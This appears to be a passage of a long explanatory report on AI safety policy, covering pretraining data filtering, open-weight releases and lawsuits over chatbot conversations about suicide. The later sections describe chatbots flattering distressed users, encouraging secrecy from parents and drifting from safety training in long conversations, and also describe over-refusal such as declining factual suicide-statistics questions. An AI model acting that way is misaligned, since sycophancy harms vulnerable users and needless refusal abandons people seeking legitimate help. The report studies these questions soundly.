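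The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, since AI made no clear difference on the long virology exercise, where everyone had the paper. The argument is weaker for a model that can find dozens of papers on its own, combine them and explain them to a beginner.

### Why this works better for facts than for abuse

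Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered this way and found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Other researchers had suggested that a model needs to see abusive text to learn to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. A laboratory technique depends on precise facts that appear in a small fraction of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. But a model can be rude without any special facts. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. They filtered medicine out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

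Filtering would probably work even less well against discrimination, because associations between names, dialects and jobs appear throughout ordinary news, fiction and conversation. A developer who removed all the text containing them would have little left to train on.

### How much ignorance filtering produces, and how long it lasts

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, they measured the loss relative to chance:

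(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that perform well on the subject. The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so the researchers used it to double-check what a less demanding one had flagged. The model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter.

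Rathi and Radford got stronger results by removing individual words and passages instead of whole documents. A document about something else can contain a few useful medical sentences, and a document filter has to keep or discard all of it. After they removed words and passages, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. After they removed whole documents, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

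Those ratios describe how much knowledge a model lacks at release, not how hard it is to teach the model that knowledge afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the teaching harder by returning to gradient ascent, this time during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of the removed ones for a step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary steps. Their model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised that only to 0.15 million.

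The improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The model also lost some knowledge of biology, though less than it lost of medicine. These token counts aren't directly comparable to the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model may quickly learn to predict the style of medical papers without learning enough to answer questions about them.

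Specialised biology models may be harder to protect. Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The developers of two well-known biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3, left many viral sequences out of the training data for their open releases. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this approach on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Much of the decline was limited to the family of viruses that includes HIV.

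Anyone who had the missing sequences could also reverse it cheaply, with no more than about $80 of computing for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, again assuming the person already had suitable data. Filtering therefore seems to protect mainly against people who lack the data or the skill to use it. Biologists share sequences widely, so the scarcity of data that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on may not exist for proteins.

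Companies have said little about their own filtering. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big laboratories "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and copyright.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

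In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published an unusually clear comparison. Its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

During that training, the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had intended to teach it this skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

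Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The original K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so the cuts did have an effect. But the released model kept about 83% of the improvement over K3:

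(81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 83%

General skill seems to have made up for most of the missing material. A program's flaws are in its code, and a model that understands code well can look for them without having memorised earlier attacks. Moonshot's test was also open-book, since it supplied the source code and a short hint. The filtered biology models also did well on open-book tests.

Biology should be harder to work out this way. Nobody can deduce everything about how a virus behaves from general principles, and a model that has never read the experimental results can't run the experiments itself. A gap in biological knowledge may therefore last longer than a gap in hacking knowledge, although better reasoning and access to search tools would shrink both.

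Moonshot's comparison does not directly test pretraining filters, because the company started from K3 and left its original pretraining unchanged. The released model had still been trained on any hacking material in K3's original data. Nobody has published a similar comparison for a model of this size trained from the beginning without such material.

A score like K3's doesn't make a model safe either. TechInformed reported that government testers found K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

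Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). By Moonshot's own figures, the version with its full hacking ability would have beaten DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, while the released version scores lower than V4.1-Flash. Moonshot's aim sets no fixed limit, because the company can release a stronger hacking model whenever a competitor does.

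Hacking had been a crime for decades, but the laws against it punish people who break into computers and don't require developers to make their models worse at hacking. Moonshot made its cuts before any law specifically required them, as companies did with their early precautions against biological weapons.

### The argument for publishing weights

Open weights make some safety research possible. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering does inside a network, and Sun and colleagues needed access to Llama's activations to find out how it interpreted "black" and "white". Outsiders who can only query a company's chatbot can't do this kind of work, and the company can change the model during a study.

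Open-weight models also let smaller companies compete. Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and Thinking Machines, another American AI company, used one to generate early training data, according to Fortune (2026). A customer can run an open model on its own servers, keep its data there and continue using the same version after the developer releases a newer one. Scientists whom Anthropic won't accept into its verification programme can also use open models.

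Moonshot adds that open models help defenders, because more organisations can use them to check their own software, including old programs that few people examine. This is a good argument in the case of hacking, where the skill an attacker uses to find a flaw also helps the owner find and fix it. But the owner then has to get everyone to install the update, because an attacker can still use the flaw on any computer that has missed it.

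Critics reply that a mistaken release can't be undone. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. If that estimate is right, restrictions on a closed model mostly provide a few months before an open model offers a similar ability without them. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, but a government could hardly prepare for a new biological threat so quickly.

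How much an open release adds to the danger depends on what people could already do without it. Withholding a model weaker than those already available for download would achieve little. The uplift trials tested older models, so their results may not hold for today's open ones.

### The congressional report and the rules for open releases

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry began in April. The investigators looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

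Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing. The congressional committees behind the warning accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, and that no American model offered the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

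Their main worry is dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to trace than phone equipment, because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

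The report also says that an American developer found in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs conclude that, at least for cybersecurity, the country can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind. The lag in their example is five months, which is within the British estimate. The lag may not have shrunk much, but the abilities that become freely available after it are now more dangerous.

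The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and building American open-weight models (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). None of the recommendations is law yet. China's *Global Times* had already quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

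A ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work could reduce dependence on them and the risk of hidden flaws in government systems. It would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, and neither would replacing them with American models, because criminals can download either kind without a federal contract. Congress could require the developers it supports to filter their data and publish a comparison like Moonshot's.

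Existing laws restrict open releases only indirectly. The EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but the most capable ones must still meet its systemic-risk requirements. California's SB 53 covers large developers whether or not they publish weights. Neither law forbids publication, and both rely partly on reporting incidents after release, when the developer of an open model can do little about those incidents.

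In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules cover free downloads, they could limit Moonshot's releases more directly than any American law does.

Testing before release matters most for open models, but leading Chinese companies rarely publish their results. China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis had examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers and found safety results for 31 of them. Only nine of those 31 had results available by launch. The companies may have done other tests privately.

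## Requests about suicide and the lawsuits against chatbot makers

Filtering the training data would do little to protect someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die. A chatbot trained without any dangerous facts could still agree that life is hopeless or encourage a teenager to keep a secret from his parents. The danger depends mostly on the person's state and the course of the conversation, and it can build up over weeks even if no single message would alarm a stranger.

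### What journalists, lawmakers and platforms already knew

In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips showed that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers put a suicide on the front page. Austrian journalists adopted reporting guidelines in 1987, and the kind of suicide that newspapers had been sensationalizing fell sharply. The World Health Organization has published advice for the media since 2000. It asks journalists not to describe methods, present suicide as a solution or attribute it to a single cause, and to tell readers where they can get help. The guidelines never asked journalists to avoid the subject, and a 2010 Austrian study linked stories about people who had got through a suicidal crisis to a fall in suicides.

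Criminal law is less consistent. England and Wales decriminalized suicide in 1961, but the same statute made it a crime to help someone else do it. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down the state's bans on advising and encouraging suicide because they violated free speech, but kept the ban on assisting. But in 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had used calls and text messages to press her boyfriend to kill himself.

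Social media companies had their own rules. Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm in 2019, after public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl. A coroner later found that material she had seen online contributed to her death.

AI developers also knew about the problem. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive language. ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and a directory of helplines elsewhere. Classifiers block some answers that go against this training.

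### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI published that post on 26 August 2025, the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

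According to Fortune, the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. They also say that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In October 2025 they added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide before Adam died.

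OpenAI replied in November that the death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work, according to Metz, a Bloomberg reporter.

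Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give a few replies that do serious harm. A user's history of suicidal thoughts doesn't settle whether the chatbot was a cause either, because people already at risk may be the most affected by a bad reply.

The Raines' case is unresolved. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge of the Superior Court of California combined it with similar suits on 3 February 2026, despite the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No jury had yet heard the Raines' claims.

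### Other suits and the few rulings so far

Lawyers filed seven of these suits on 6 November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune, the lawyers claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI had withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

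The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the eight cases described in the lawyers' request for coordination. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so protections for children would not have covered most of them.

One of the newest suits concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family says he had no history of mental health problems, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to years of earlier risk, as it did in its answer to the Raines. The boy also died about six months after OpenAI reported large improvements in how ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide, so the case may test the newer safeguards as well as the old ones.

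Much of the litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a defect caused the harm but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the families to prove negligence. The families reply that the company chose to design a chatbot that encourages emotional intimacy, and that this design is a defect.

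The plaintiffs have one helpful ruling, from a case against another company, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. The first point in George Mason University's (2026) list of the ruling's points is that Character.AI may count as a product under liability law. The judge made no finding about what caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury will decide them.

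Causation may be harder to settle than the product question. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, treats both as unsettled. American courts have often regarded suicide as a person's own act, so that someone else's wrongdoing does not count as its legal cause, though they make exceptions. Doctors and journalists warn against attributing a suicide to a single cause, but each side in a lawsuit has a reason to do so.

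A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI asked for it to be paused while a state court dealt with the mother's death, but the Daily Journal (2026) reported that the judge refused in April 2026 because the state case might not resolve everything. That ruling was also procedural.

State governments have taken a different legal approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so it could win even if the families lose.

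### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged the main technical weakness in its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that they work best in short, common exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

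The word "degrade" is slightly misleading, because a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters. The replies change because the text before them changes, as with Grok's replies to extremist threads. A short opening message is close to the examples used in safety training. After several hundred messages, the text also contains the model's earlier concessions and the tone that it and the user have settled into. OpenAI hasn't published a full explanation, but this one fits how language models work.

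Ordinary training gives limited protection because raters usually compare two answers at one point in a conversation rather than judging the conversation as a whole. A warm, agreeable reply can be the better of the two every time, even if 300 such replies in a row leave someone more isolated.

Tests on single questions also miss the effects of earlier conversation. In a 2025 RAND study, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, with no conversation history. They compared the responses with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. ChatGPT and Claude usually declined to answer the most dangerous questions directly and were inconsistent on those of medium risk.

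An invented example shows how much such a test could miss. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to 0.1% of a distressed user's first 100 messages and to 2% of the next 100. A test that used only opening messages would find it 99.9% safe. The chance of getting through all 200 messages without an unsafe reply is:

0.999^100 × 0.98^100 ≈ 12%

So about 88% of these conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. The calculation treats each reply as independent, which is probably wrong, because an unsafe reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next one. Unsafe replies would then be concentrated in fewer conversations, with more in each.

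Some warning signs are also spread across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a person might show signs of distress in one conversation and ask a seemingly ordinary question in another. The question is concerning only to someone who knows about the first conversation. A nurse, a novelist or a grieving parent could ask the same question for good reasons, so a developer can't fix this by blocking the question.

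### What OpenAI changed and what it measured

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, whichever model the user had chosen. At the end of September it introduced parental controls, which let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and alert them if the system detects acute distress. The controls work only if parents set them up and the teenager uses the linked account. In January 2026 the company started estimating users' ages from how they use the service. When the estimate is uncertain, users get the teenage version, which adults can leave by proving their age.

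The main measurements of the model itself come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is rough because such conversations are so rare that a small change in how OpenAI detects them would change the figure a lot.

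More than 170 clinicians helped write and rate answers for an updated version of GPT-5. On over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated grader rated 91% of the new model's answers as fully meeting the company's standard, up from 77% for the version released in August. That is about 61% fewer failures, and OpenAI estimated a similar reduction, 65%, in real use. In a comparison of 630 answers, clinicians counted 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

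These tests deliberately used hard cases, so a 9% failure rate doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. But OpenAI also set the standard itself, and clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were about halfway between chance and complete agreement. Some of these conversations may have no answer that most experts would endorse.

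OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. It didn't say whether this was a percentage of replies or of whole conversations. If it was a percentage of replies, most conversations with 20 equally difficult replies could still contain a failure.

The May 2026 update dealt with risks that emerge gradually. A separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In its tests, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

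OpenAI published no starting rates, but a success rate can't exceed 100%, so the first figure, a 50% improvement, means the model had been giving the safe response in at most two thirds of these tests. The tests were therefore either much harder than the long conversations on which OpenAI had reported a rate of over 95% seven months earlier, or of a different kind. Either way, the earlier figure had made the problem look closer to solved than it was.

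The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could understate what a person had disclosed, or make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal who isn't. OpenAI found no loss of quality in everyday chats.

All of this evidence comes from the company the families are suing, and it measures what the model writes rather than whether fewer people were harmed.

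### The case against refusing to talk

A developer could avoid most of these failures by having the model decline the subject and give a helpline number. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) argues that this abandons people when they most need support, while simply doing what they ask can make things worse. It cites studies of crisis lines in which callers became less suicidal during calls with an empathetic listener. Other research has found that asking people about suicidal thoughts doesn't plant the idea. Someone who has just confided in a chatbot for the first time may take a stock refusal as proof that nobody wants to listen.

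In the RAND study, Gemini often declined even factual questions about suicide statistics. A student or a worried friend has good reason to ask them, and refusing to answer protects hardly anyone.

Banerjee and colleagues propose to rule out harmful text first and then choose the most supportive of the safe replies. To do the first part, they train a copy of the model on harmful answers, see which parameters change most, and move the original in the opposite direction:

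new parameters = original parameters − λ × (largest changes in the harmful copy)

A larger λ removes more of the harmful behaviour but risks damaging other abilities. A second model then steers each word towards empathy, sensitivity, truthfulness, helpfulness and a non-judgmental tone. Subtracting parameters makes harmful text less likely but not impossible, so the first step is not the hard constraint the researchers call it. Putting safety before tone is still sensible, and it resembles OpenAI's safe-completion training, where a kind reply is not excused for being dangerous.

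In their added claim, the Raines object that OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse conversations about self-harm with guidance to let people feel heard, offer crisis resources and not end the conversation. Many counsellors would approve of that guidance for a ten-minute conversation, but it is much riskier for a chatbot that is available all night, forgets or misreads what it was told last week, and can't ask a colleague for help.

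Refusing dangerous details while continuing to talk seems the best general policy, but it needs a limit on how long the chatbot handles the conversation alone, because a crisis line can send help. In August 2025 OpenAI referred some threats against other people to the police, but not cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. Weeks later it announced that in such cases it would try to contact the parents of users under 18, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. Extending that policy to adults could reduce the benefit of letting people talk, because they may avoid confiding in a chatbot that might report them.

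In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The Lebanese boy's father argues that AI's benefits, such as medical research, don't come from chatting with a 15-year-old. That is a strong argument against companion characters for children, but a weaker one against letting teenagers use a general assistant, because they also use it for homework and a ban would remove a place where some of them first admit that they are in trouble.

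### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for tools such as customer-service bots. This definition is probably broad enough to include ChatGPT.

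To offer such a chatbot under SB 243, an operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family suing under this law wouldn't have to prove that a chatbot is a product, but it would still have to show that the violation caused the harm.

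Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or several other harms. He thought the stricter bill could amount to a total ban for minors. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, after parents had testified to Congress about their children's use of chatbots (Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of October 26, 2025* (2025)). The act would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check ages.

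From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, that it has many distressed users, or that it repeatedly shows the same notice to people it isn't helping. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine's conversations alone would have added more than 100 referrals.
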